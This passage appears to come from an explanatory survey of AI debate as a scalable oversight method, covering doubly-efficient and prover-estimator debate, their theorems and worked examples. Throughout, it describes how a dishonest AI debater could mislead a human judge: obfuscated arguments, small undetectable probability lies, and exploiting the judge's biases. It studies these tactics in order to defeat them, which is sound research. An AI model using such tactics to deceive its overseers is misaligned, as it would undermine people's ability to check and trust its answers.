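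The test works only if Bob can produce questions whose answers he secretly knows, and Alice cannot tell them from the questions in her argument. Some problems don't allow this. For example, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output of a cryptographic hash function to an input. If the problem is to find an input that produces one particular output, Bob cannot prepare an example with a known answer, because he would have to solve the same problem to do so. But if the required output can vary between questions, Bob can easily set the test by picking an input, running the function and asking Alice to find an input that produces the result.

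A reader objected that the copy of Alice could reply "I don't know". Irving's team, which was developing the idea, agreed that this would count against her only if Bob's questions were known to be about as hard as hers. The team had no useful way to make that condition precise.

Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote short passages from the other's text to point out a contradiction or an unsupported statement. The reply was that this works and is close to how developers would probably run debate in practice, but the arguments must be short enough to write down. The method therefore reaches MA, not PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* presents a protocol with the same requirement.

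The requirement is more restrictive the longer an argument becomes when people have to understand every step. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, and according to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. A human-readable version of the system's reasoning should then be at most polynomially longer, but that can still be far too long. If the length grows as the cube, 1,000 steps of the system's reasoning become a billion steps for people.

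### The same weakness in amplification

Amplification goes wrong in the same way when the person's subquestions include some that the AI system can't reliably answer. Suppose the person ends up with 1,024 subquestions like the leaves in the coin example. The system gives the likelier answer to each, so it gets 1,023 right and one wrong. The person combines the answers correctly but reaches a false conclusion. Another set of 1,024 subquestions might have only correct answers and lead to a true conclusion. A spot check would almost never find the error in the first set, so the person would have to work through the whole tree to tell the two sets apart. An unlucky choice of subquestions can cause this even if nobody is dishonest.

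The connection matters because Barnes and Christiano mostly did not expect developers to train systems by debate. Barnes told Filan that the eventual method would probably look more like amplification, though Irving perhaps took debate more seriously as a training method. Barnes and Christiano studied debate partly because it is easier to try with people. Simulating an amplification tree with 30 questions takes 30 people, none of whom is allowed to see the whole problem, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge. They expected that if a dishonest strategy could win debates, amplification could go wrong in a corresponding way.

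### Knowledge learned from data

Barnes and Christiano hypothesize that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and learning patterns from data. Debate is designed to check reasoning. It has more trouble with a pattern that a system relies on only because the pattern held throughout its training.

Suppose Alice says that arguments about energy solve a certain kind of physics problem more reliably than arguments about forces, and Bob disagrees. In principle, they could settle this as in the prime-counting debate. Alice would say how often each approach had worked in the first half of the training data and in the second half, and Bob would dispute her figures for one half. But the debaters retain only an intuition from training and don't remember the individual examples, so Bob cannot know which half to dispute.

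In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes (2021) explains a method that Christiano proposed for this kind of knowledge. The example is a collection of labelled dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. A neural network might learn that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves, or that any picture with many white pixels at the bottom shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs, but the white-pixel rule fails on a husky on grass. People who know nothing about dog breeds would still find the rule about fluffy dogs more plausible.

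Imitative generalisation uses that human judgement to choose between the rules:

1. A program searches for a set of written instructions, *z*, for labelling the photographs.
2. People judge how plausible *z* is before they see how well it works. They also use *z* to label the photographs whose breeds are already known.
3. The program looks for the instructions with the highest total of log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Here *P*(*z*) is the plausibility people give to the instructions, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they give to the correct label *y* for photograph *x* when following *z*.
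4. People use the best instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them.

If people found the rule about fluffy dogs 1,000 times more plausible than the white-pixel rule, it would score higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9 with natural logarithms, because the rest of the score is equal. People can't realistically give such numbers directly, so they would compare pairs of instructions, and models would learn to predict their judgements. These models only have to imitate people on the kind of material they trained on. People's judgements of plausibility determine how what is learned from the old photographs applies to the new ones.

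The advantage for debate is that the system goes through its training data once and produces instructions people can consult. Debaters could then appeal to them whenever an argument rested on experience. To settle the dispute about energy and forces, they would look up the recommended approach to that kind of problem.

The hardest part is deciding what form the instructions should take. A text describing everything a network knows about images would be extremely long, and people might not understand a text about protein folding at all. The instructions could instead be a neural network with notes attached, such as "this neuron detects dogs' ears". People would then judge whether the notes made sense together, and would be suspicious if a "husky detector" depended only on a "snow detector". The method must also guard against the trivial instruction to copy whatever a large neural network outputs.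 That instruction would fit the old data very well, but people would learn nothing from it. Barnes calls the method a research proposal more than an algorithm, and told Filan that no version they had in mind seemed likely to work.

### Learning what the judge will accept

The theorems about debate describe debaters who already know how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that debate is a training method, and that training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists. They also doubt that AI systems will outdo people mainly by solving harder computational problems. If the extended Church–Turing thesis is right, even a very capable system probably cannot solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems. When a system such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has more likely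 learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

Lechner and colleagues study a model with many rounds. In each round, Alice answers a yes-or-no question, she and Bob exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which rules the judge might be following, but not which one the judge uses. They see the verdicts but never the true answers. The researchers count how often Alice's answer is wrong.

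Lechner and colleagues first consider debaters who cooperate to find the right answers, and define a number called the debate learning dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the debaters, however well they play, if the adversary chooses every question and every verdict but must stay consistent with at least one of the judge's possible rules. The researchers proved that this number is exactly the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee when they use no randomness and their judge always follows the true rule. Because the debaters may never find out that an answer was wrong, they have to keep track of how many mistakes they would have made under each rule that is still possible. The optimal strategy searches through every way the debates could continue, with no limit on computing time, so the result leaves open whether debaters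 with limited computing power could learn equally well.

The usual aim of winning as many debates as possible can make learning fail. Suppose there is only one question, and Alice can support her answer with either of two arguments. With one, the judge rules correctly whatever Bob replies, and with the other, the judge adopts whichever answer Bob's reply supports. Alice doesn't know which is which.

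If Bob only wants to minimise his losses in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, because Alice might have the unbeatable argument every time. He could then simply agree with her. There is a one in four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob agrees, the judge accepts her answer and she has no reason to change it, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at least 250. Lechner and colleagues propose counting a loss against Bob only if he could have won that round, a measure known as regret. Bob's best strategy is then to oppose Alice every time, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

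In another example, Alice can defend a correct answer successfully only if she guesses which of two arguments the judge will accept, so winning does not reliably show that an answer is correct. Opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even if they minimise regret, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating systems. But their cooperating debaters aim to minimise mistakes, and which answers were mistaken is never revealed in their model, so a developer could not reward that aim directly. Developers make debaters compete because nobody can assume that debaters share this aim.

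Wrong verdicts do more damage here than in ordinary learning. Suppose every question has the same answer, and the judge rules correctly in three of the four possible debates about each one. Cooperating debaters can then keep the expected number of mistakes below nine, however many rounds there are. But if the verdict is also wrong in a random third of rounds, whatever the debaters do, the chance of a correct verdict falls to ¾ × ⅔, or one half, and the verdicts carry no information. In 3,000 rounds with about 1,000 such errors, the debaters should expect at least 1,500 mistakes, which is no better than guessing.

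More generally, for every dimension *d* there is a set of possible rules for which *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, some methods keep the number of mistakes close to *k* when *k* is large. Lechner and colleagues also found a randomised strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average.

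## Doubly-efficient debate: writing the whole argument down

Bounded debaters can still settle a question if the whole argument is short enough to write out, because Bob can then check every step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras built a protocol on this idea in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, released in 2023 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Alice writes down every step, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

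Their motivating example is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma in such a document can cost millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but hiring experts to read each draft in full would make training far too expensive. Brown-Cohen's post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official. Moses wrote laws that state legislators passed without knowing how much power a few key phrases gave him. An equally expert opponent with a reason to look for those phrases could have pointed them out.

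### One disputed step in a million

The debate is about a procedure, which is a list of instructions that may include questions for people. Alice says the procedure returns "yes", and Bob says it returns "no".

1. Alice writes out the whole run, including the answer she expects a person to give to each question.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier entries that the step depends on.
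3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, putting at most one question to a person. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose the procedure checks a contract with 1,414 clauses for contradictions. For each of the about one million pairs of clauses, it has a person judge whether the two conflict, and it returns "yes" if no pair conflicts. If each judgment took a minute, a person working full-time would need about eight years to make them all.

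Suppose clauses 212 and 987 conflict, but Alice says the contract is consistent. Her run has to contain an entry for that pair. Either the entry falsely says "no conflict", or it says "conflict" and her final "yes" doesn't follow. Bob runs the procedure himself, predicting each answer, and finds the first place where Alice's version goes wrong. If he points to the pair, the judge shows a person the two clauses, and the debate is over in about a minute.

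In the general proof, if the procedure returns "yes", Alice can write down the true run, and every step Bob might point to is correct. If it returns "no", any run ending in "yes" must contain a step that doesn't follow from the entries before it, because a run without such a step would be the true run, which ends in "no".

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call this "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to run the procedure, and the judge needs far less. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power. Within this model, they prove what had been a hope, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

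The honest debater can be much weaker than its opponent, as long as it can run the procedure. This partly answers Chen and colleagues, who doubt that real debaters will be evenly matched, but the proof still requires one debater to be honest.

### The theorems

In the bounds, *T* is the number of steps in the procedure, *S* is the memory it uses, and *l* is the length of a question asked of a person. *K* measures how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in people's answers, and matters only when those answers vary. O(1) means at most some fixed number, however long the procedure is.

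| Human answers | What Alice writes | Debater time | Judge time | Questions to people | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Midpoints | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) | Always |
| Fixed | The whole run | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) | Always |
| Random | The whole run, with probabilities | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) | At least 3/5 of the time |

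The factor log *T* appears because recording a position in a run of *T* steps takes about log₂ *T* bits. If each pair of clauses in the contract counts as one step, *T* is about a million and log₂ *T* is about 20. Ignoring constants, each debater then does about 20 million operations. If two clauses together take 16,000 bits, the judge does about 320,000 operations and asks one question.

The protocol with midpoints is the 2018 midpoint debate, restricted to programs that finish in a feasible number of steps, so Bob can find the wrong half by running the program. Halving therefore works for bounded debaters too, provided they can run the computation it divides. Writing out the whole run saves the judge from reading complete snapshots of the program's memory.

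The same protocols work when nobody has supplied a complete plan or solution in advance. Alice first writes down a proposed solution, called a witness, and the debate is about a procedure that checks it. The procedure can consult people. This covers every problem in NP if people's answers are fixed, and every problem in MA if they are random. For fixed answers, the theorem gives the debaters' time as O(*T*), but its proof uses the protocol described above, which takes O(*T* log *T*). The bounds also assume that an honest Alice already has the solution, so they exclude the time needed to find it, which may be far longer than the time needed to check it.

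During training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge's questions go to real people. After training, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras would keep running the debate without asking people anything and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The answer's reliability then depends on how well Bob has learned to find errors, since no person checks the step he chooses or his decision to stay silent.

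### Competing cloud servers

Computer scientists had already used competing provers to check ordinary computations. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client who hands a program to several cloud servers and wants the right result even if some of them lie. They built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and found it practical on real cloud servers. Kol and Raz (2014) also designed a protocol for delegating work to two or more competing clouds.

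Canetti, Riva and Rothblum have a second, one-round protocol for computations that can be split across many processors and finished quickly. It relies on turning logic into arithmetic, which doesn't relativise and so can fail when the computation includes human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate avoids that technique. It also allows for disagreement between people, which doesn't arise when the model is of servers running a known program.

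### When people give different answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and gives Alice this plan:

1. Find the existing studies.
2. Leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw.
3. Keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
4. Combine the results using a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
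5. Measure how the studies differ and look for reasons.

Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, and readers will disagree. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore treat the oracle's answer as random, as if the procedure picked a person by chance each time and asked them. Alice now has to say how likely a "yes" is. The debaters then draw the answer together:

1. Alice states the probability *p* that a person would say "yes".
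2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most *p*, Alice records "yes"; otherwise, she records "no".
4. Bob can stop the debate here if he thinks that *p* is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to *p*.
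5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the run is the verdict.

For example, Alice says that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in a certain study. The copies give 0.70 and 0.62, which add up to 1.32, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.32. Since this is below 0.75, Alice records "yes" and leaves the study out. If Bob thinks that only 60% of people would see a clear flaw, he can stop the debate and have the judge ask them.

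The draw is fair if at least one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other, because adding a fixed number to a random one and keeping only the fractional part gives another random number. Cross-examination makes the numbers independent because neither copy sees the other's number. When answers are fixed, the protocol needs no copies, and "cross-examination" means only that the judge can go straight to the disputed step without reading the rest.

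The joint draw also solves a problem that the 2018 paper left open, in which Alice claimed that 1,000 coin tosses all came up heads. Here she can state only that the probability of heads is one half, and the draw decides each toss, so her chance of getting 1,000 heads in a row is the same as with real coins.

The guarantee for random answers is weaker than for fixed ones. Suppose the procedure outputs "yes" at least two-thirds of the time when the right answer is yes, and at most one-third of the time when the right answer is no. The protocol then has completeness 3/5, so an honest Alice defending a true answer wins at least 60% of debates. It has soundness 2/5, so a dishonest Alice defending a false answer wins at most 40%. Repeating the debate widens the gap. An honest side that wins each debate 60% of the time wins a majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time.

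### Small lies that add up

A dishonest Alice could still make every stated probability slightly too high, by an amount too small for anyone to detect. Over a million steps, these small lies might together change the conclusion. The theorem does not cover procedures where this could happen.

Let *M* be the procedure, *O* the answers people actually give, and *O*′ the answers of a slightly different population. Let *δ* be the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of "yes" to any single question. *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every *O*′ and every input,

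|P(*M* says "yes" with *O*) − P(*M* says "yes" with *O*′)| < *K* × *δ*.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras compare the average of many yes-or-no answers with whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. Suppose 1,000 people each give the wrong answer 0.1% of the time. The average share of "yes" answers changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, so *K* is about 1. But a procedure that asks everyone and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd will be wrong about 43% of the time, so its *K* is in the hundreds. They argue that trying to calculate such a statistic accurately is almost meaningless, because one wrong answer can reverse it.

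The condition works because an Alice who tells only tiny lies behaves exactly as an honest Alice would with a slightly different population. The protocol almost always catches a stated probability that is wrong by 1/(150*K*) or more. If all her lies are smaller than that, they change the probability of a "yes" by less than *K* × 1/(150*K*) = 1/150, however many steps there are.

To catch such small lies, the judge needs many human answers, because the number needed to measure a probability to within some margin is proportional to one over the margin squared. The margin here is proportional to 1/*K*, so the number of answers grows as *K*². Running the whole procedure with real people takes at most *T* answers, so debate saves human effort only when *K* is well below √*T*, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

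The constants also matter in practice. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192*d*² log 100 answers to the disputed question, where *d* is 150*K*. With natural logarithms and a *K* of 1, that is about 20 million answers, whereas a person could run the million-step procedure directly with at most a million. A tighter standard bound on sampling error would reduce the 20 million to about 3.3 million, which is still more than running the procedure directly would take. The theorem therefore guarantees fewer answers only for much longer procedures. The judge collects these answers only if Bob objects, and only for the one question in dispute, but few questions could justify millions of answers.

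If the caffeine plan uses people's answers about 200 studies, small changes in those answers could at worst add up, so *K* is at most about 200. At *K* = 200, the formula requires about 800 billion answers. *K* would be lower if the conclusion rarely depended on a few studies, but someone would have to show that before relying on the result.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a proof of a version of this theorem, checked by Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. This version uses different constants and takes its random numbers from outside the debate. The published paper says to trust the formal version's constants over its own. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step".

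### Why the factoring trick fails

In the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048, Alice claimed that whole ranges of numbers contained no factor, although neither debater had done the divisions. Doubly-efficient debate requires her to write out the work behind any such claim.

A smaller number, 999,962,000,357, is 999,979 × 999,983. One procedure for testing whether it is prime is to divide it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root and return "prime" if every division leaves a remainder. That takes almost a million divisions. To defend "prime", Alice has to write down a nonzero remainder for 999,979, where the true remainder is 0. Bob does the same divisions and points to the false entry, and the judge checks it with one division. Alice gains nothing from not knowing where the factor is, because Bob can find her error by checking what she wrote.

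Alice could never finish writing out the run for RSA-2048, because it would contain more than 10³⁰⁸ divisions. But the debaters could use Fermat's test instead. If Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime, she then has to write a false result for one of the squarings or misreport the final result, and Bob can find the error almost instantly.

The coin argument fails for a similar reason. It relied on claims about coins that neither debater had seen, but in doubly-efficient debate the judge must be able to check each step by following the instructions or asking a person. If people could look at the coins, Bob could predict their answers, and if they couldn't, claims about the coins couldn't be steps in the run.

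### What the honest debater has to supply

The protocol works only if the honest debater can write out a complete argument that people could check step by step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call this a key requirement and limitation. This requirement explains why their result doesn't go beyond MA, the limit that Barnes and Christiano had given for bounded debaters. The protocol greatly reduces the work people must do to judge such an argument, but it doesn't help when an AI system has good reasons for its answer that nobody could write out in full in a form people can follow.

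*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an extreme example in which a human-checkable argument might have *T* steps, where *T* is the number of items in a language model's training data, while the model has learned a shortcut that takes only *T*^(1/100) steps. If *T* were ten trillion, the shortcut would take one or two steps, but the honest debater would still have to write out all ten trillion steps of the human-checkable argument.

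The honest debater also has to predict people's answers very accurately. With fixed answers, a single wrong prediction is enough for a dishonest Bob to win, even if it doesn't affect the conclusion. If an honest Alice predicts each of the million answers about the contract with 99.9999% accuracy, there is still a 63% chance that she makes at least one mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras ask whether approximately correct predictions could be enough, but they leave the question open. The version for random answers allows errors in the stated probabilities, but only if they are well below 1/(150*K*).

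Another limitation is privacy. Someone might want a judge to confirm that a solution exists without revealing it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that if the opponent's honest strategy is efficient, a debate cannot in general hide the solution from the opponent and the judge together. Such a debate can be turned into an argument from a single prover with the same guarantees, and the paper shows that these arguments can't hide the solution either.

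### Attempts to shorten the argument

Recursive debate avoids writing ten trillion steps by letting Alice use the model's shortcut and expand only the steps that Bob disputes. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this brings back obfuscated arguments, because Alice can again give answers that neither debater can check.

The post's proposed remedy is for Bob to test a fresh copy of Alice with planted questions, whose answers he secretly knows. These can be about prime factors, hash functions, friendships or logic. For a friendship question, he takes a random network, makes 300 of the people in it friends with one another, and asks whether the network contains 300 mutual friends. For a logic problem, he can choose a solution first and then write conditions that it satisfies.

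These methods work because Bob can design the question to fit the answer. But the questions in a real argument may follow a complicated pattern, and the post gives no general way for Bob to match it closely enough to fool the copy.

The post then considers restricting debate to subjects in which each kind of question is about as common as its opposite. Suppose the questions are about routes on a map that never visit the same place twice. Bob picks two towns, a distance and a route between them. If his route is no longer than the distance he picked, he asks whether there is a route of at most that distance. If it is longer, he asks whether there is a route longer than that distance. Either way, his route proves the answer is yes, and the restriction ensures that neither kind of question looks unusual.

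But the restriction requires too much of the debaters. Finding a short route is easy for a computer, while deciding whether there is a route longer than a given distance is NP-hard. If both kinds of question must be about equally common, honest debaters who can answer the easy ones will also face many they can't feasibly answer. The post therefore rejects this restriction and leaves open which classes of problem planted questions could handle.

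*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* had raised a different form of the underlying question, asking whether an honest debater could always have an efficient strategy even when the human-checkable argument is too long to write. Its conference slides list obfuscated arguments as future work. In a comment on the 2024 post, the researchers reported finding a different protocol with better properties.

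## Prover-estimator debate: putting probabilities on each subclaim

A debater who knows that an argument contains a mistake, but not where, can still estimate how likely each part is to be wrong. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol that requires only such estimates from one debater, Bob. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, and Alice bets that some of his probabilities are wrong. If neither debater can find the mistake, Alice doesn't know which way to bet.

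Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't point to them, and the programmer who wrote it probably can't either. In an ordinary recursive debate, the reviewer would have to pick out a faulty part, but in prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can say that the function almost certainly has a bug somewhere and that any given line is probably fine.

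In July 2026, the researchers replaced some of the rules in a corrected version of their paper. Under the 2025 rules, Bob estimated the probability of each subclaim in order, and each estimate could depend on the answers to earlier subclaims. Under the corrected rules, he gives one joint distribution over all the subclaims.

### The rules

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and Alice splits a claim into *q* subclaims *d* times before a person judges what is left. The rules also use the stability number ρ. If each of Bob's probabilities for the subclaims is off by at most ε, the probability they imply for the main claim is off by at most ρε.

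1. Alice answers yes or no.
2. Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is yes. The judge draws a random yes or no with that probability, and Alice scores 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if the draw matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
4. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which is a probability for every combination of true and false.
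5. The judge draws one combination from Bob's distribution and works out whether it would make the current claim true. The result settles Alice's bet.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's estimate for it is the total probability of the combinations in which it is true.
7. The debaters repeat steps 3 to 6 until Alice has split a claim *d* times. She then bets on Bob's estimate for the last subclaim, and a person judges whether it is true.

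Bob's score is the negative of Alice's. The rounds count down from *k* = *d* to *k* = 1, and in round *k* Alice's bet pays

*s* × (*v* − *p*) / ρ^*k*.

Here *p* is Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim, and *s* is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if "too high" and 0 if "about right". The value *v* is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if it makes the claim false. In the last round, *k* is 0 and *v* is the person's verdict.

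Over many draws, *v* averages to the probability that Bob's new distribution implies for the claim. Suppose he gave the claim 40%, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 70%. Alice gains 0.3/ρ^*k* on average if she said "too low" and loses the same amount if she said "too high". She must choose before she sees his new distribution, so she gains only by predicting how he will contradict himself.

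After step 2, Alice no longer has to defend her answer. She can gain by showing that Bob's probability for a subclaim is too high or too low, even if this exposes one of her own subclaims as false.

The last subclaim concerns a few entries in a long argument that nobody writes out in full. The judge gets each entry from a fresh copy of Alice, which sees the question and the entry's position but not the debate. For example, if the subclaim is that step 501 of a calculation follows from step 500, copies of Alice supply the two steps and the judge checks them. Like cross-examination, this ties Alice to one fixed argument.

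### Why the rewards grow

If ρ is 4 and Alice splits claims twice, she can score 1/64 for her first answer, and her bets are worth up to 1/16, 1/4 and 1. These increasing stakes protect an honest Alice from a Bob who lies early and corrects himself a little at a time.

Suppose a drug works if most of 12 studies support it, and 8 of them do. A study supports the drug if it passes most of 12 checks, and each of those 8 studies passes 8. At both levels ρ is 4, because the conclusion fails only if at least 2 of the 8 supporting items, a quarter of them, are wrong.

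Alice correctly says that the drug works. Bob gives this only a 20% chance of being true. Alice can now expect 0.2/64 from the first draw instead of 1/64, so the lie saves Bob 0.0125. She says his estimate is too low.

Bob could now give accurate probabilities for the studies. Those probabilities would imply that the drug works, which contradicts his 20%, and he would lose 0.8 × 1/16, or 0.05.

Bob could also keep lying by claiming an 80% chance that two of the eight supporting studies are wrong, with every pair equally likely. This again implies a probability of 20% for the claim about the drug, so Alice's bet gains nothing on average. But Bob now gives each supporting study an 80% chance of being right, so his error on any one of them is only 20 percentage points. If he does the same with the checks, his error on each check is only 5 points.

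| When Bob stops lying | His error by then | Size of the bet | His expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| When he rates the studies | 0.80 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| When he rates the checks | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Never, so the person's verdict exposes him | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Bob loses 0.05 whichever option he chooses, which is four times what the lie saved him. He can divide his error by at most ρ at each level, and the bet grows by a factor of ρ to offset this. If every bet were worth only 1/64, he would lose less than 0.001 with the third option, so he would gain overall by lying.

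An honest Alice can therefore follow a simple strategy. She always bets in the direction of the truth and picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from it. If his first estimate is off by ε, her expected score is at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1) + ε × (1/ρ^*d* − 1/ρ^(*d*+1)).

Bob's best reply is to be accurate from the start, and Alice then scores 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

### An argument with sixteen leaves

Now suppose Alice lies with an obfuscated argument, answering yes to a question whose right answer is no. She splits her claim into four subclaims and can split each of those into four more. Her answer is right only if all sixteen of these final claims, the leaves, are true. Both debaters know that exactly one leaf is false, but neither knows which one.

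In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess a path to the false leaf and would reach it one time in sixteen. In prover-estimator debate, he can describe what he knows by giving Alice's answer a probability of zero and saying that exactly one of her four subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one.

| Claim | Bob's distribution over its four parts | Chance that all four are true | Bob's earlier estimate for the claim |
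|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's answer | Exactly one is false, each with probability 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| The subclaim Alice picks | All are true with probability 3/4; otherwise exactly one is false, each equally likely | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Bob's new distribution implies his earlier estimate at both levels, so Alice's bets gain nothing on average. Each leaf is false with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so Bob gives the last leaf a 15/16 probability of being true.

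Alice has one more bet, on whether 15/16 is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 1/16 when the leaf is true and loses 15/16 when it is false. The leaf is true in 15 out of 16 debates, so her expected gain is 15/16 × 1/16 − 1/16 × 15/16, or zero. Her expected gain from saying "too high" is also zero. She scored nothing for her first answer because Bob gave it a probability of zero. If she had answered no, she would have scored 1/ρ³.

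Bob has to give a joint distribution because separate estimates would lose information. If he had said only that each of the four subclaims is 75% likely to be true, and the judge had treated them as independent, the chance that all four are true would have been 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Alice could have exploited the contradiction between that figure and his estimate of zero.

A commenter on the post asked what happens if Alice knows where the mistake is and Bob doesn't. In this example, she would steer the debate to the false leaf, say that Bob's 15/16 is too high, and gain 15/16. If ρ is 4, that is 60 times what she would have earned by answering honestly. Irving replied that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows. They should be the same model or similar ones, and Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the context she works from. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able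 to steer the debate to subclaims where Bob cannot defend his estimates.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has an argument that people could check in a polynomial number of steps. Neither debater has to write out this argument, whereas the honest debater would have to in doubly-efficient debate. This reduces the debaters' work, but the protocol still handles only questions that have such an argument.

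| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x*, *n* | A question and its length |
| μ | The distribution that the questions come from |
| *L*(*x*), *A*(*x*) | The right answer and Alice's answer |
| 𝒜 | The strategies available to Alice, such as every model of a given design and size |
| *q*, *d* | The number of subclaims in each split, and the number of splits |
| ρ | The stability number |
| *V* | Alice's total score in a debate |
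| γ | The fraction of questions on which an assumption may fail, less than one half |
| η | The extra score that Bob may let a dishonest Alice gain, which can be as small as he likes if he is large enough |

**Completeness.** Suppose that some strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers the question, every subclaim and every entry in the underlying argument, for all but a fraction γ of questions. Suppose also that its way of splitting claims is ρ-stable for all but a fraction γ. Then Alice has a strategy in 𝒜 such that, against any Bob, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions,

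E[*V*] ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

E[*V*] is her average score over the random draws in the debate. The guarantee holds even if Bob has unlimited computing power.

**Soundness.** For every strategy in 𝒜 that Alice might use, there is a Bob such that, averaged over questions from μ,

E[*V*] ≤ P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)] / ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

This Bob is a circuit of size O(*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²), and each of its gates may query Alice's model.

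With ρ = 4 and two splits, an honest Alice can therefore count on a score of about 0.0156 per debate. An Alice who is right on 80% of questions can be limited to 0.0125 plus η. So training that maximises her score should push her towards right answers.

Provability is the requirement that Alice's model can answer every subclaim. Irving explained in the comments that stability alone would not be enough. A debater could rewrite any problem in arithmetic over numbers other than 0 and 1, much as in the proof that IP = PSPACE, to produce plenty of independent evidence for the right answer, but no model could answer the resulting questions.

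Soundness requires neither provability nor stability. Even if Alice splits claims in an unstable way or into subclaims that nobody can answer, Bob can still stop her from gaining by lying. But the guarantee for an honest Alice may fail. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe.

Barnes had always considered obfuscated arguments a problem of completeness, since a judge who rejects every suspect argument stays safe. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but thought the protocol did not solve the examples in the original post and should not much change anyone's view of whether recursive methods have this problem. Irving agreed, and said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that researchers still had no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

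The theorem also assumes that the person's final verdict is correct. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, imagined people who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice could choose subclaims to exploit this bias. Bob could try to predict the biased verdicts, but these may be inconsistent, so Alice could catch him either disagreeing with the person or contradicting himself. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut for a calculation that people could in principle carry out in full, and that a systematic bias could make the full calculation wrong even without debate. His proposal to let Bob replace a small fraction of the human answers would protect against some of these errors.

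### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

The soundness proof has to produce a Bob who does as well against every dishonest Alice as he did in the sixteen-leaf example. It uses an idea from research on prediction. A particular patient will either survive for five years or not, so Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what it could mean for a program to be right that the patient's chance of surviving is 50%.

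Their answer is to test the program as a medical board might. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached. The outcomes are either real or random draws from the program's probabilities. If no efficient test can tell which kind the board has received, the program's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth. In symbols, every test *T* in some family must satisfy

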